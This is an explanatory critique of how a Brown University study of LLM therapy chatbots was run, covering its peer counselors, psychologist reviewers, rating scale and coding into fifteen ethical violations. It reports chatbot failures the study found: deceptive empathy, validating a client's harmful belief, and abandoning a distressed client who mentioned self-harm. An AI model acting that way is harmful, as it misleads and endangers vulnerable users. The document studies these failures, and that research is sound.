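# How the Brown University study of therapy chatbots and professional ethics was done, and what its method can show

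## What is the Brown study, and who did what in it?

The Brown study is a qualitative study of how chatbots behave when told to act as therapists. Computer scientists at Brown University carried it out with mental health practitioners, and Zainab Iftikhar, a doctoral candidate, led the work. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, October 2025) reports the main result, a list of 15 ways in which such chatbots break the profession's ethical standards. The violations fall under five themes: lack of contextual adaptation (one-size-fits-all advice), poor therapeutic collaboration (lecturing clients, or agreeing with their harmful beliefs), deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and lack of safety and crisis management.

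A second paper from the same project, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), compared chatbots with human counselors. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Together, the 2024 and 2026 versions of this comparison paper give many details of the method that are missing from the ethics paper.

### LLM counselors and their prompts

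A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates replies to what a user writes. Iftikhar and colleagues use "LLM counselor" to mean an LLM prompted to act as a therapist. They avoid "LLM therapist" because they argue against using LLMs as therapists at all.

An LLM counselor differs from the general-purpose model underneath only in its prompt. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), the press release for the ethics paper, Iftikhar explained that a prompt guides a model's output without changing the model or giving it new data. One of her examples was "Act as a cognitive behavioral therapist to help me reframe my thoughts." People share such prompts on TikTok, Instagram and Reddit. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* describes a system prompt as a set of ordinary-language instructions that runs behind the scenes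 and shapes every response. Many of the mental health chatbots that companies market to consumers are general-purpose models with a system prompt.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The Brown team left out fine-tuned models, reasoning that most people who look for personalized therapy from an LLM prompt a public one. On Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented personas, one called Therapist had held more than 40 million conversations by the time the ethics paper went to press. It claimed to be a licensed counselor with CBT training, while a small notice below the chat told users to treat everything it wrote as fiction.

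Earlier researchers had reported that prompting a model with the techniques of an evidence-based therapy improved its clinical performance. But a counselor with good clinical technique can still act unethically, for example by leading a client through a textbook exercise and then abandoning them minutes later at the first mention of self-harm. Iftikhar wanted to know whether the same kind of prompting also makes a model follow professional ethics codes, such as that of the American Psychological Association (APA).

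The ethics paper's two formal research questions are which ethical, therapeutic and practical risks practitioners observe while they develop and evaluate LLM counselors, and how to sort those risks and map them onto existing codes of conduct. The team set out to find and name kinds of failure. Neither question is about how often failures happen or requires a comparison with an unprompted model.

### The therapy, and the people who deliver it

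The therapy in the prompts was cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talk therapy. Aaron Beck developed it in the 1960s on the theory that thoughts, feelings and behaviors are interconnected, according to Johns Hopkins Guides' *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT)*. A client learns to notice, question and revise unhelpful thoughts.

The CBT sessions that the Brown team worked with follow a fixed sequence. The client describes an event, then the thoughts it set off, the feelings that came with them, and the behavior that followed. The client and counselor then look for an error in the thinking, and the client works out a more helpful thought to replace the old one. CBT practitioners call this last step reappraisal.

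One record that Iftikhar and colleagues print in the comparison paper shows every step from event to new thought. The event was an unexpected panic attack. The client thought that they were not doing enough and might lose confidence in their ability to be there for their daughter. The feelings were stress, anxiety and a lack of motivation, and the behavior was avoiding caregiving. The thinking error is listed as "fortune telling", which means treating a feared future as certain. In the new thought, the client resolved to look after themselves out of love and to accept that fear may come. Few therapies break down so neatly into numbered steps, and Iftikhar and colleagues give this as one reason CBT sessions are easy to simulate with an LLM.

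Two groups with very different qualifications judged the LLM counselors. Peer counselors are laypeople who have learned some CBT techniques and support others online. The seven in this study came from Cheeseburger Therapy, which Science Near Me's *Cheeseburger Therapy* lists as a text-based emotional support service where people chat with a trained peer or a trained AI. The 2024 version of the comparison paper gives the length of their training as 15 to 20 hours, and the 2026 version gives it as 25 to 40.

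Licensed psychologists must meet licensing requirements that peer counselors don't, and these vary from place to place. In California, for example, a first-time applicant needs a doctorate and at least 1,500 hours of supervised professional experience to take the first of two exams, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Licensure As A Psychologist*. Licensed psychologists also answer to a board, which can revoke their license for ethical violations.

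The peer counselors were still well placed to observe the chatbots, because they knew the method and spent far more time with the chatbots than the psychologists did. But a peer counselor who calls a reply unethical is giving a trained layperson's opinion, while a psychologist is applying a code they must follow in their own work.

### Two papers from one project

The dates are easy to muddle, because the same project has surfaced four times in about two years.

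The first version of the comparison paper appeared as a preprint in September 2024, while the peer counselors were still being observed. Two psychologists scored the sessions in that study for competence in CBT. Iftikhar and colleagues published the ethics paper on 15 October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Brown issued its press release on 21 October, the day before the paper was due to be presented at the conference in Madrid.

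News sites picked the story up again in March 2026, although there was no new study. Perryman (2026), in *Study Shows That AI Chatbots Aren't Ready to Be Therapists?*, written for the charity MQ Mental Health Research, described the October conference paper and used the same quotes from Iftikhar as Brown's release. Readers that spring could easily have mistaken the story for new evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

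The final version of the comparison paper came out in October 2026. Its authors had submitted it in May 2025, before the ethics paper appeared, and revised it in January 2026. By then the panel had grown to three psychologists, and the authors also drew on the observation of the peer counselors.

Both papers use the same 27 reconstructed sessions. Iftikhar and colleagues say so in the ethics paper, where they refer readers to the dataset from their 2024 work. Neither paper therefore counts as an independent replication of the other. The comparison paper is useful because it describes the shared material more fully.

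### Who did what

The ethics paper combines evidence from peer counselors, who tried LLM counselors on themselves and talked about what went wrong, and from psychologists, who read transcripts that the researchers had prepared.

| Who | Material | How much | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven peer counselors | Their own chats with an LLM counselor, in which they played the client | 110 self-counseling sessions | Revised prompts, and problems to raise with the group |
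| Iftikhar, as observer | The peer counselors' weekly discussions | 60 meetings | A record of the risks that the peers described |
| The researchers | Public transcripts of human peer counseling | 27 transcripts | 27 reconstructed sessions with an LLM counselor |
| Three licensed psychologists | The reconstructed sessions | 27 sessions | Written evaluations, then interviews |
| The researchers | The practitioners' comments | From all ten practitioners | 15 violations in five themes |

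The observation ran from 18 May 2023 to 12 October 2024. The researchers call this 18 months, but it is closer to 17. During that time the peer counselors wrote and revised system prompts based on CBT and tested them on seven models: GPT-3.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from Meta, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic. The researchers gave no advice on the prompts or on how to judge the results. They had worked with the platform for about four years but neither owned nor operated it.

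For the other source, the researchers took old transcripts in which a human peer counselor had helped a real client, fed the client's messages to an LLM counselor running on GPT-4, and kept the model's replies. Both the clients and the human counselors had agreed to make their anonymized conversations public. The team used transcripts to avoid testing the model on people in distress. The clients never received the model's replies, so none were hurt when an LLM counselor abandoned a lonely client in one of these sessions.

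Four of the ethics paper's five authors are in Brown's computer science department. The fifth, Sean Ransom, works in the psychiatry department at LSU Health Sciences and at a CBT center in New Orleans. The team relied on his knowledge of clinical psychology to connect the findings to the literature on ethics.

### Which transcripts the psychologists read

In their abstract, Iftikhar and colleagues describe the evidence as "qualitative analysis and expert evaluation of N = 137 sessions". That total includes 110 self-counseling sessions and 27 reconstructed ones. The psychologists evaluated only the 27 reconstructed sessions.

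The peer counselors' own chats with the AI models stayed private, and the psychologists did not review them. Even the researchers based their analysis on what the peers said in the weekly discussions, not on the content of the chats. Perryman writes that peer counselors held sessions with the models and that three psychologists "then reviewed the conversations", which wrongly suggests that the psychologists read those same chats.

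The abstract makes the mistake easy, since a reader will naturally take "expert" to mean the psychologists. The rest of the paper often uses "mental health practitioners" for both groups together, so a sentence about what practitioners noticed may come from a psychologist's reading of a transcript or a peer counselor's memory of a chat. Some of the coverage was accurate. Brown University's original release correctly describes the psychologists' material as simulated chats based on original human counseling chats, and *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines*, a news article on the same conference paper, gives the split of 110 and 27.

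This difference affects how well each finding is supported. For about four-fifths of the 137 sessions, the study had only the accounts of the people who held them. The finding of gender bias, for example, draws on one peer counselor's report that messages about a female perpetrator were often flagged as breaking the platform's terms, while the session continued as normal when the perpetrator was male. The report may well be accurate, but no psychologist read the chat and outsiders can't check it. The finding that an LLM counselor abandoned a distressed client is better supported. A psychologist read that transcript and called the reply "absolutely unethical", and anyone can check the judgment because the team has released the 27 reconstructed sessions with the psychologists' evaluations.

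Readers of the ethics paper can usually identify the kind of evidence from the labels on the quotations. P1 to P3 are the psychologists, and P4 to P10 are the peer counselors.

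## What did the seven peer counselors do for eighteen months?

The seven peer counselors spent the study trying to build a chatbot that could do their job. They wrote instructions for an LLM, tested it on problems from their own lives, met online to discuss what had gone wrong, and rewrote the instructions. Iftikhar followed this work from May 2023 to October 2024 and documented the faults the counselors described.

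Lay helpers who had taken a short training course held the self-counseling conversations. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI therapy chatbots regularly commit ethical violations, Brown study finds* wrongly attributes these conversations to psychologists. How far to trust the helpers' reports depends partly on what their training had prepared them to notice.

### The platform and its training

Cheeseburger Therapy was running at least four years before ChatGPT came out. Dixon (2018), a computer scientist on the platform's team, described it in a talk as a casual online community where people could discuss troubling situations anonymously with a trained helper. Members could also train to help others. The team wanted support to cost less, reach more people and carry less stigma.

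The helper and client communicate only by typed messages, and the helper tries to take the client through the whole CBT sequence in one sitting. The 27 public conversations that the Brown team later reused lasted 1 hour 40 minutes on average, and the longest lasted more than four hours.

The training consists of online modules that teach peer counselors to listen actively, restate what a client has told them, and help the client question a thought and replace it. The modules don't teach them how to handle a crisis, as Iftikhar and colleagues point out in the comparison paper. So a peer counselor is well placed to notice that a chatbot skipped a step of the method or missed the client's main worry, but when the subject is suicide, they are judging a task they weren't trained to do.

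The counselors began experimenting after prompting emerged as a way to steer public models. They wanted to see whether an LLM could lead an entire CBT session the way they did. The 2024 version of the comparison paper describes a prompt based on the platform's existing manual for training humans, with techniques from CBT and from Nonviolent Communication, a method of talking about feelings and needs without blame. The prompt took the model through a session phase by phase.

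### How the counselors revised a prompt

Each round started with a system prompt. A counselor chatted with the model as the client, bringing a real problem of their own, and watched for moments when the model departed from the method or gave poor support. At the weekly remote meeting, the group discussed what happened in the chats and what to change. They then edited the prompt and tried the new version in more chats.

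Iftikhar and colleagues describe one edit that instructed the LLM to ask about the client's values. Such an edit could fix the kind of fault that a counselor labeled P6 described. P6 explained that a human counselor starts by asking what is going on in the client's life and what the client is trying to move toward. The LLM went straight into CBT, and P6 called the session "shallow because it didn't explore what truly matters."

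The omission matters because CBT ends with a new thought that the client has to find believable. A woman who dreads a family dinner, for example, may care most about her independence or about being a good daughter. A different thought would help in each case, so the model's suggestion is a guess if the conversation never covers what matters to her.

The instruction about values may not have been enough, assuming it was still in the final prompt. When the psychologists later read sessions with the LLM counselor, P2 complained that the advice in one of them had nothing to do with the client's culture, religion or values. The client had already explained that they came from the Global South, had disobeyed certain rules, and felt sad at seeing their mother hurt, so the model didn't need to ask. It still answered with a general reminder about self-worth.

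The group also debated whether to give the chatbot a persona, and decided against it. Iftikhar and colleagues say the choice was meant to help them understand what human counselors bring to a session that a model can't replicate, or that would be unethical to automate. This is an odd reason for people trying to build the best chatbot they can, and it sounds more like the researchers' question than the counselors'. There is no sign that the researchers broke their rule against giving advice on the prompts, but after four years of collaboration each side probably knew what interested the other.

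Leaving out a persona also made the counselors' chatbot different from products such as the Therapist character on Character.AI. A persona would probably have produced more of the human-sounding phrases that the practitioners objected to, so leaving it out seems unlikely to have made the chatbot look worse in that respect.

It is not entirely clear who else worked on the prompt. According to the 2024 version of the comparison paper, a licensed therapist helped evaluate it during development, but in the ethics paper only the seven peer counselors appear at this stage.

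Most people improve a prompt in roughly this way, by trying it and fixing what annoys them, but it's a poor way to measure whether a particular edit worked. A new chat differs from the last one in problem, wording and sometimes model, and an LLM can answer the same message differently each time. To isolate the effect of the values instruction, the group would have had to run many matched conversations with and without it. They had no particular reason to do that, since they were trying to get a working chatbot.

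The cycle ended with a GPT-4 prompt that the group judged safe and consistent with CBT. The researchers used a GPT-4 prompt from this work to produce the 27 reconstructed sessions. The version they used must predate the preprint about those sessions, which came out in September 2024, while the observation continued until 12 October.

### Seven models, with very different amounts of time

The counselors must have tested the seven models unevenly, because four of them were released during the observation. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were available when it began. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, more than halfway through the period. Llama 3.1 followed in July. Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, which left the counselors 17 days to try it, or two or three weekly meetings.

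Iftikhar and colleagues write in the ethics paper that the 15 risks persist across LLM architectures and prompt strategies, but they don't break down the 110 self-counseling sessions by model or show which risks turned up in which model. A reader can accept that the counselors saw similar problems in several models, but the paper doesn't establish that all seven models showed all 15 risks. For Llama 3.2, it's hard to see how anyone could have found this out in the time available.

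The reconstructed sessions all ran on GPT-4, so the counselors' discussions are the study's only evidence about the other six models.

### What counted as data

The researchers analyzed the 60 group discussions, not the chats, so the ethics paper could include a fault only if a counselor noticed it and thought it worth raising. The meetings were meant to improve the prompt, so a chat that went smoothly would have given the group less to talk about. This is a sensible way to collect problems, but the discussions are useless for estimating how often problems occur.

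The group met 60 times in about 73 weeks, or most weeks. If the counselors shared the chats evenly, each held about 16, or roughly one every four or five weeks. There were fewer than two chats per meeting, so the group had time to discuss them in detail.

Iftikhar attended 18 of the meetings and reviewed recordings of the other 42. The attendance figure comes from the comparison paper. The ethics paper describes a longitudinal ethnographic study, which many readers will take to mean that a researcher was present throughout. Ethnography means studying a group by spending a long time with it in its usual setting. In a hospital ward, an ethnographer would learn things that a recording misses. These meetings were online, so the recordings kept nearly everything people said. The main loss is that Iftikhar couldn't ask follow-up questions in the 42 meetings Iftikhar didn't attend. But the counselors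 may have spoken more freely without a researcher on the call.

To protect confidentiality, Iftikhar and colleagues also paraphrased the quotations from the peer counselors. The quotations in the ethics paper come from the same meetings and are probably paraphrased too, although they appear in quotation marks with no note saying so. Paraphrasing is a reasonable precaution when seven people have discussed their own troubles and their colleagues could recognize them, but it means readers can't rely much on any single word. For example, when P5 reports that the platform "frequently" flagged certain messages, "frequently" may be P5's word or the researchers'.

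The labels on the quotations also need some caution. A line about "humanizing an experience that is not human" is attributed to P9 in the ethics paper and to P5 in the comparison paper. Another remark, praising the LLM counselor for validating a client while reframing negative thoughts, is attributed to P9 in the 2026 version of the comparison paper. In the 2024 version, nearly the same words appear in the feedback on the reconstructed sessions, which the two psychologists had evaluated. Renumbered participants could explain the first mismatch. The second looks like a psychologist's comment mislabeled as a peer counselor's. Neither mismatch changes a finding, but the labels are too unreliable for counting how many counselors reported a given fault.

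### What long observation can catch

Many evaluations of mental health chatbots look at one reply to one message. The peer counselors sat through whole sessions for months, and several of their complaints were about problems that a single reply wouldn't show. P6 found that the model rushed through the method with long replies and no back-and-forth. P4 described it naming three thinking errors in a row near the end of a session. P7 said it didn't check whether the client's new thought contained another error before moving on.

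A long reply can look thorough when read alone, but by the tenth one, the conversation feels like a lecture to the client. Iftikhar and colleagues make a similar point in the comparison paper. Their practitioners disliked lengthy messages, while people in earlier research may have preferred AI replies partly because of features like length.

In self-counseling, the counselors were also the clients, so they knew whether the model had picked out what was bothering them. This gave them an advantage over the psychologists, who could tell from the transcripts that a reply sounded generic but didn't have the client's own knowledge of the problem.

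One counselor, P5, reported that the LLM still made quite a few mistakes but that P5 was "knowledgeable enough" to steer it back. From this, Iftikhar and colleagues derive one of their 15 violations, which they call knowledge gaps: people who can't recognize bad therapy are more exposed to the chatbot's errors than people who can recognize it and correct the chatbot. A test with a fixed list of questions would have missed this, because nobody in such a test corrects the model.

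P5's remark also suggests that the self-counseling sessions may have gone better than an ordinary user's would. But the counselors sometimes looked for faults, which could have made the sessions go worse. They asked the models difficult questions about suicidal thoughts, and P5 compared what happened with a female and a male perpetrator in the story. Even if those chats began with a real problem, they were partly tests that an ordinary user wouldn't run, so there is no simple way to adjust the counselors' experience up or down to get a rate for the public.

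When one counselor described a strange reply in the group discussions, the others could compare it with their own chats and suggest a cause, which an individual questionnaire wouldn't allow. But people who meet every week for over a year also come to share a vocabulary and expectations. Once the group had agreed that the model lectures its clients, each member would be more likely to notice lecturing in the next chat. Any agreement among the seven counselors by the end is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view independently.

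This kind of data can show that a type of failure exists, how it unfolds, and why a trained person objects to it. Some reports are still ambiguous without the transcript. P7 recalled that the LLM counselor "said my own actions are a contributing factor" to P7's mental health issues, and the researchers present this as gaslighting. They may be right, but CBT does teach that behavior can keep distress going, for example when an anxious person avoids everything that frightens them. A competent therapist might say something similar, with better timing and more tact. Because the chats are private, an outsider can't tell whether the model blamed P7 unfairly or explained a standard idea badly.

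### The counselors judged their own work

The counselors who reported the chatbot's faults had also written its instructions. In the limitations section of the comparison paper, Iftikhar and colleagues write that this dual role may have biased the assessment. They also acknowledge a possible conflict of interest, given wider concerns about how AI will affect human roles, particularly in care work. The limitations section of the ethics paper doesn't mention the problem, although its list of 15 violations draws heavily on what the counselors reported.

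Counselors who fear that a chatbot will replace human helpers may dwell on its failures, while those who have spent a year improving its prompt may be biased in its favor. Neither paper reports how the seven counselors felt about their own future. The platform also has an interest in whether AI can provide therapy as effectively as people. Its undated listing on Science Near Me advertises a human-versus-AI therapy tournament to find out.

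The counselors wanted the chatbot to work, which makes the faults they found somewhat more convincing. A hostile tester can quickly make almost any chatbot fail, and the developer can reply that a better prompt would have prevented it. That reply is weaker if a fault survived the counselors' revisions, because they kept revising their prompts for more than a year. But the ethics paper doesn't record which faults they tried to remove, or how many times, so readers can't distinguish a fault that persisted despite those attempts from one that nobody tried to fix.

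As a partial remedy, the researchers recruited psychologists who had not helped write or test the prompts, and did not tell them whether each session came from a human or an LLM. This check works well for the faults that both groups reported, such as lecturing and agreeing with harmful beliefs, but it does little for the reports of gender and religious bias, which came from the counselors' private chats.

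The psychologists also couldn't correct for the quality of the prompt, since every reconstructed session used the counselors' instructions. Someone with more experience of LLMs might have written a prompt that avoided some of the failures. Iftikhar and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that it assumes technical and clinical knowledge many users lack. That is a fair answer for someone who copies a therapy prompt from TikTok, but it is less convincing as a defense of a general claim about LLMs, because a company could hire people with both kinds of knowledge.

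The counselors considered the finished GPT-4 prompt safe, which is the best clue to which way they leaned. They would hardly have done so if they had wanted to make the chatbot look bad. Yet the LLM counselor that abandoned a lonely client in a reconstructed session, without offering any crisis resource, also ran on a GPT-4 prompt from this work. The human counselors' lack of crisis training seems a likelier explanation for this discrepancy than any wish to protect their jobs.

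## How did the three psychologists judge the sessions?

Three licensed clinical psychologists read the sessions separately, scored them on a scale of CBT skill and wrote comments. Each read 54 transcripts, which covered the 27 reconstructed sessions and the 27 human sessions they were based on. In the ethics paper, Iftikhar and colleagues mention only the reconstructed sessions, so readers have to go to the comparison paper to learn that the psychologists also read the human sessions and weren't told which were which.

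### Who the psychologists were

The researchers found the three psychologists by snowball sampling, in which the first people recruited suggest others they know. It's a common way to reach busy specialists, but it tends to produce a group with similar training and views. All three had experience with CBT, lived in the same country and followed that country's ethics code. Iftikhar and colleagues don't name the country, but one psychologist's comment about 988, the US crisis line, suggests it was the United States.

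The researchers also describe the three psychologists as experienced in evaluating ethical violations, but don't say what that experience was. A psychologist who has heard complaints for a licensing board would be much better prepared for this task than one who has only taken the usual ethics courses.

The 2024 version of the study had two psychologists and the ethics paper has three, but neither gives the date when the third one joined. The date matters a little because the first results went online in September 2024, and anyone who joined after that could have read them.

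Neither paper states whether the psychologists knew Sean Ransom, the clinical psychologist among the authors. He was the only psychologist on a team of computer scientists, so his contacts would have been a natural place to start a snowball sample. Ransom also helped interpret the reviewers' comments. If the reviewers were his colleagues, the judgments and part of their interpretation came from the same professional circle. The judgments could still be right, but they would be less independent than "three licensed psychologists" suggests.

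### The rating scale

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) has 11 items, each scored from 0 (incompetent) to 6 (excellent), for a maximum of 66. The usual threshold for competence is 40, or about 3.6 points per item. Six items cover general skills: setting an agenda, using the client's feedback, understanding the client, interpersonal effectiveness (such as warmth and sincerity), collaboration and pacing. The other five cover CBT itself: guiding clients to their own discoveries, focusing on the thoughts that matter most, having a strategy for change, applying the techniques and using homework.

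Clinical trials and training programs already use the scale, so researchers can compare a new score with many earlier ones. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes an unrelated study in which a chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of 65 sessions. The researchers could compare the chatbot's performance with a baseline for human therapists, which they took from a meta-analysis, a pooling of results from many studies.

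The scale suits the Brown sessions less well than it suits ordinary therapy. The item on understanding includes how well a therapist picks up nonverbal communication, and a typed chat has almost none. The item on homework includes reviewing what the client did since the last session, but these clients had only one session.

The CTRS also has no item for safety. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly cover some of the LLM's most serious failures, such as cutting off a client who mentions self-harm. A counselor who did this might lose points for warmth or collaboration, but the total would look the same as if the counselor had been slightly cold and bossy throughout. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, who built a framework called TherapyGym for testing therapy chatbots, use the CTRS to measure how faithfully a chatbot follows CBT, and a separate set of labels for risks such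 as failing to address harm or abuse.

### The written questions and the interview

After each session, the psychologists wrote a comment, with four prompts to choose from:

- what seemed most different from what a human might ask
- the most impactful or compelling thing the counselor did to guide the session
- what the counselor could have done better
- how the session differed from CBT in the psychologist's own practice

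They could respond to just one of these, and the instructions directed them to the most interesting aspects of the session.

After reading both versions of a session, the psychologists filled in a comparison survey. They wrote down what each counselor had noticed that the other hadn't. Then they chose which counselor had better understood the client's problem and applied the method, and they could also answer "both" or "neither".

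Finally, the psychologists gave their impressions in a 30-minute interview. The description is unclear about whether each psychologist had half an hour or all three shared it. Even with half an hour each, they would have had about a minute for every pair of sessions, so they can't have discussed many transcripts in detail.

### Were the psychologists looking for ethical violations?

In the ethics paper, Iftikhar and colleagues write that the psychologists "independently evaluated the sessions for ethical violations and therapeutic harm." But the survey questions that the researchers print in the comparison paper are about the quality of the CBT and the differences between counselors, and none mentions ethics, harm or a code of conduct.

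Both statements could be true. The researchers may have given separate instructions about ethics, or raised the subject in the interviews. But the ethics paper includes no instructions, form or interview questions, and refers readers to the earlier comparison study for its data. The simplest reading is that the psychologists evaluated the sessions once, as CBT, and the researchers later searched the comments for ethical problems.

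If so, the psychologists noticed violations while looking for something else, as a doctor checking a chest scan for pneumonia might notice a broken rib. That doesn't make the violations less real, and the findings may be more convincing because nobody suggested them. But if the psychologists didn't report a violation in a session, we can't conclude that there was none.

The abandoned client is a good example of an unprompted finding. In a comment that Iftikhar and colleagues print in the comparison paper, the psychologist says the profession's ethics codes specifically forbid abruptly abandoning a distressed user. The printed questions don't mention ethics, so it's hard to attribute that reaction to a leading question.

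Because the comments were open-ended, they can't be used to count violations. If one psychologist wrote about over-validation after a session and the other two wrote about the session's slow pace, those two may have disagreed about the over-validation, missed it, or found the pace more interesting. With a checklist of the 15 violations, three psychologists reading 27 sessions would have made 1,215 yes-or-no judgments, and readers could have calculated from them how common each violation was and how often the psychologists agreed. The researchers couldn't have used that checklist at the time, because they derived the 15 violations partly from these comments, but they could have asked the psychologists to apply it afterwards.

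Many of the comments also began as criticism of technique. One psychologist's comment that a session was more like a lecture than therapy was a natural answer to the question of what the counselor could have done better. It became evidence of an ethical violation only when the researchers coded it as one.

### Could they tell which counselor was the LLM?

Withholding the counselor's identity is a form of blinding, which researchers use to keep expectations from influencing judgments. Without blinding, a psychologist who dislikes the idea of AI therapy might mark down a reply they would accept from a person.

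The psychologists were only partly blinded. At the start of the comparison survey, they read that a human had conducted one of the two sessions and an AI the other. They only had to work out which was which, and the first prompt on the feedback form had already encouraged them to look for things a human wouldn't ask.

The psychologists also had plenty of clues about which transcript came from the LLM. Both transcripts in a pair contained the same client's messages, which made differences in style easy to notice. The human counselors made small talk, typed things like "ooof", and in one session mentioned a husband's cultural background. The LLM wrote long explanations of CBT and sometimes repeated a refusal to help word for word. The client had originally been answering the human, so the client's messages could fit the LLM's questions less well.

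Some of the comments suggest that the psychologists worked out which counselors were people and which were chatbots. In one sample of feedback on a human session, the psychologist called the counselor "really beautiful in her ability to relate with the client." The word "her" suggests that the psychologist probably thought the counselor was a person. In the ethics paper, several comments on the reconstructed sessions refer to "the chatbot".

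The word "chatbot" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers may have added it. In the ethics paper, the comment about the 988 crisis line is credited to P1 and describes what "the chatbot" needed to do. The 2024 comparison paper has nearly the same comment, but it uses "the counselor" and credits Psychologist 2. Either the psychologist made the point twice in different words, or somebody edited it.

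Iftikhar and colleagues count phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive empathy because a language model has no self that could understand anything. The same words would be ordinary kindness from a human counselor, so a psychologist had to know or assume that an LLM had written them to object to them as deceptive. This isn't a flaw in the finding, since real users usually know they are talking to a chatbot, but it means that the blinding gives the finding no extra support.

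Blinding could have helped with other faults, such as ignoring a client's culture or agreeing with a client who believed that her father wished she had never been born, so its failure would matter more there. How much it failed is unknown because neither survey used the usual check, which is to have the raters guess who or what produced each item and count the correct guesses. The psychologists don't seem to have shared a prejudice against the LLM, since one of the two in the 2024 version preferred it in most of the sessions.

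### How far did the psychologists agree?

Psychologist 2 chose the LLM in 20 of the 27 sessions (74%) and the human counselor in only one (4%). Psychologist 1 chose the human in about 15 (55%). Psychologist 2 valued adherence to the method, while Psychologist 1 valued warmth and a good relationship with the client. Iftikhar and colleagues wrote at the time of a "high variation" in the ratings, even though the two had similar training in CBT.

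An intermediate version of the comparison paper, which seems from its references to date from 2025, gives a different picture. It has three psychologists and a statistic for their agreement, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between sessions:

ICC = variation between sessions ÷ (variation between sessions + variation between raters + random error)

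A value of 1 means that the raters gave identical scores to sessions that differed from one another, and a value near 0 means that the scores are almost no help in telling which session was better. The researchers used a strict form of the statistic, so a psychologist who always scored one point higher than the others would also have lowered the value.

The ICC is easy to misread because it depends on the sessions as well as the raters. In each of the two invented cases below, two raters score four sessions on one item.

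| Case | Rater | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sessions | A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| | B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | |
| Varied sessions | A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 |
| | B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |

In both cases, the raters agree on two sessions and are one point apart on the other two. In the first case, one point is as large as the gap between a better session and a worse one, so the disagreement obscures the differences between sessions. In the second, the sessions differ so much that one point hardly matters.

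In the 2025 version, Iftikhar and colleagues report ICCs above 0.60 for both human and LLM sessions, which counts as good agreement under the guideline they used. The two exceptions were both in the human sessions, where the ICC was 0.54 for pacing and 0.26 for interpersonal effectiveness. An ICC of 0.26 is poor by the same guideline.

The psychologists may have disagreed about how warm the human counselors were, or they may have found nearly all the counselors warm, which would leave little variation to agree on, as in the first case above. The 2024 comments suggest at least some real disagreement, because one psychologist praised the counselors' warmth while the other complained that they talked too much about themselves.

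It is odd that the study reported highly variable ratings in 2024 and good agreement a year later. Adding a third psychologist could have changed the figures. The sessions may also have been rescored, since the 2025 version refers to "Psychology Re-evaluation Datasets". Or the two descriptions may concern different judgments, since two psychologists can give a session similar marks for its agenda and homework and still disagree about which counselor they would send a client to.

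All of these figures concern skill in CBT. The ethics paper does not report how often the psychologists agreed that something was an ethical violation. Iftikhar and colleagues write that all three objected to the session in which the LLM reinforced the client's belief about her father. Most of the other comments on reconstructed sessions are each attributed to a single psychologist, so readers can't tell whether the other two would have agreed.

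Scoring sessions by computer would not remove the problem of unreliable raters. When Huang and colleagues automated the CTRS in TherapyGym, they had to guard against bias and unreliability in the LLM's scores.

### Why the scores disappeared

In the published 2026 version of the comparison paper, Iftikhar and colleagues no longer analyze the CTRS scores as measurements. Instead, they use the CTRS items to organize their description of what the counselors did well and badly. The data they described releasing in 2024 included a score for each of the 11 items in every session, but in the 2026 version each session comes with only the psychologists' written feedback, although a caption in the appendix still mentions CTRS scores.

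The researchers first argued against the numerical ratings in the 2024 version, saying that a scale built to measure human competence may be unsuitable for AI and that the ratings had high variance. The variance is a weak reason if the good agreement reported in 2025 was correct. The mismatch between the scale and AI is a better reason. For example, interpersonal effectiveness includes sincerity. If an LLM says "I can wholeheartedly empathize", one psychologist might give a high score for the kind words and another a low score because nobody means them. Both would be using the scale reasonably, and the average of their scores would be hard to interpret.

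There may also have been problems with the data. The 2024 version includes a sample record of one psychologist's ratings, in which the 11 items sum to 38, just below the threshold for competence, but the total is listed as 54. The values may be placeholders that only show the format, so the mismatch is weak evidence of errors in the real scores.

Dropping the scores avoided giving a false impression of precision, but it means other researchers can't use the published version to compare these counselors with chatbots scored elsewhere on the CTRS, or to recalculate how well the psychologists agreed. The list of 15 violations is unaffected, because Iftikhar and colleagues did not use CTRS scores in the ethics paper and worked instead from what the psychologists wrote and said.

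## How did comments become fifteen ethical violations?

The psychologists had written mostly about the quality of the therapy, and the peer counselors had met to improve their prompt. Iftikhar and colleagues used thematic analysis to turn both sets of comments into a list of ethical violations. In this method, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages of text, then merge and group the codes until a small set of themes covers the material.

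Suppose a researcher labels one comment "lecturing", because it compares a session to a lecture, and another "long replies". After reading more comments, the researcher may decide that both describe a model that leaves the client too little room to speak, and merge the two codes. In the ethics paper, both kinds of comment are grouped under a violation called conversational imbalance.

### From 41 codes to 15

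Iftikhar and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The team coded the comments asynchronously, meaning each person worked in their own time, and produced 41 codes.
2. Iftikhar, Sean Ransom and Harini Suresh met to compare codes. They discussed where they agreed, disagreed or overlapped, and reduced the 41 codes to 15.
3. Iftikhar went through every comment again and applied the 15 codes.
4. Iftikhar and Ransom, the team's clinical psychologist, discussed the themes and examples and tied them to the literature on ethics.

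The 15 codes are the 15 violations. The ethics paper doesn't include the original 41 codes, so readers can't see which the researchers merged and which they dropped. It also doesn't report how many comments support each violation, so a violation could rest on thirty comments or only one.

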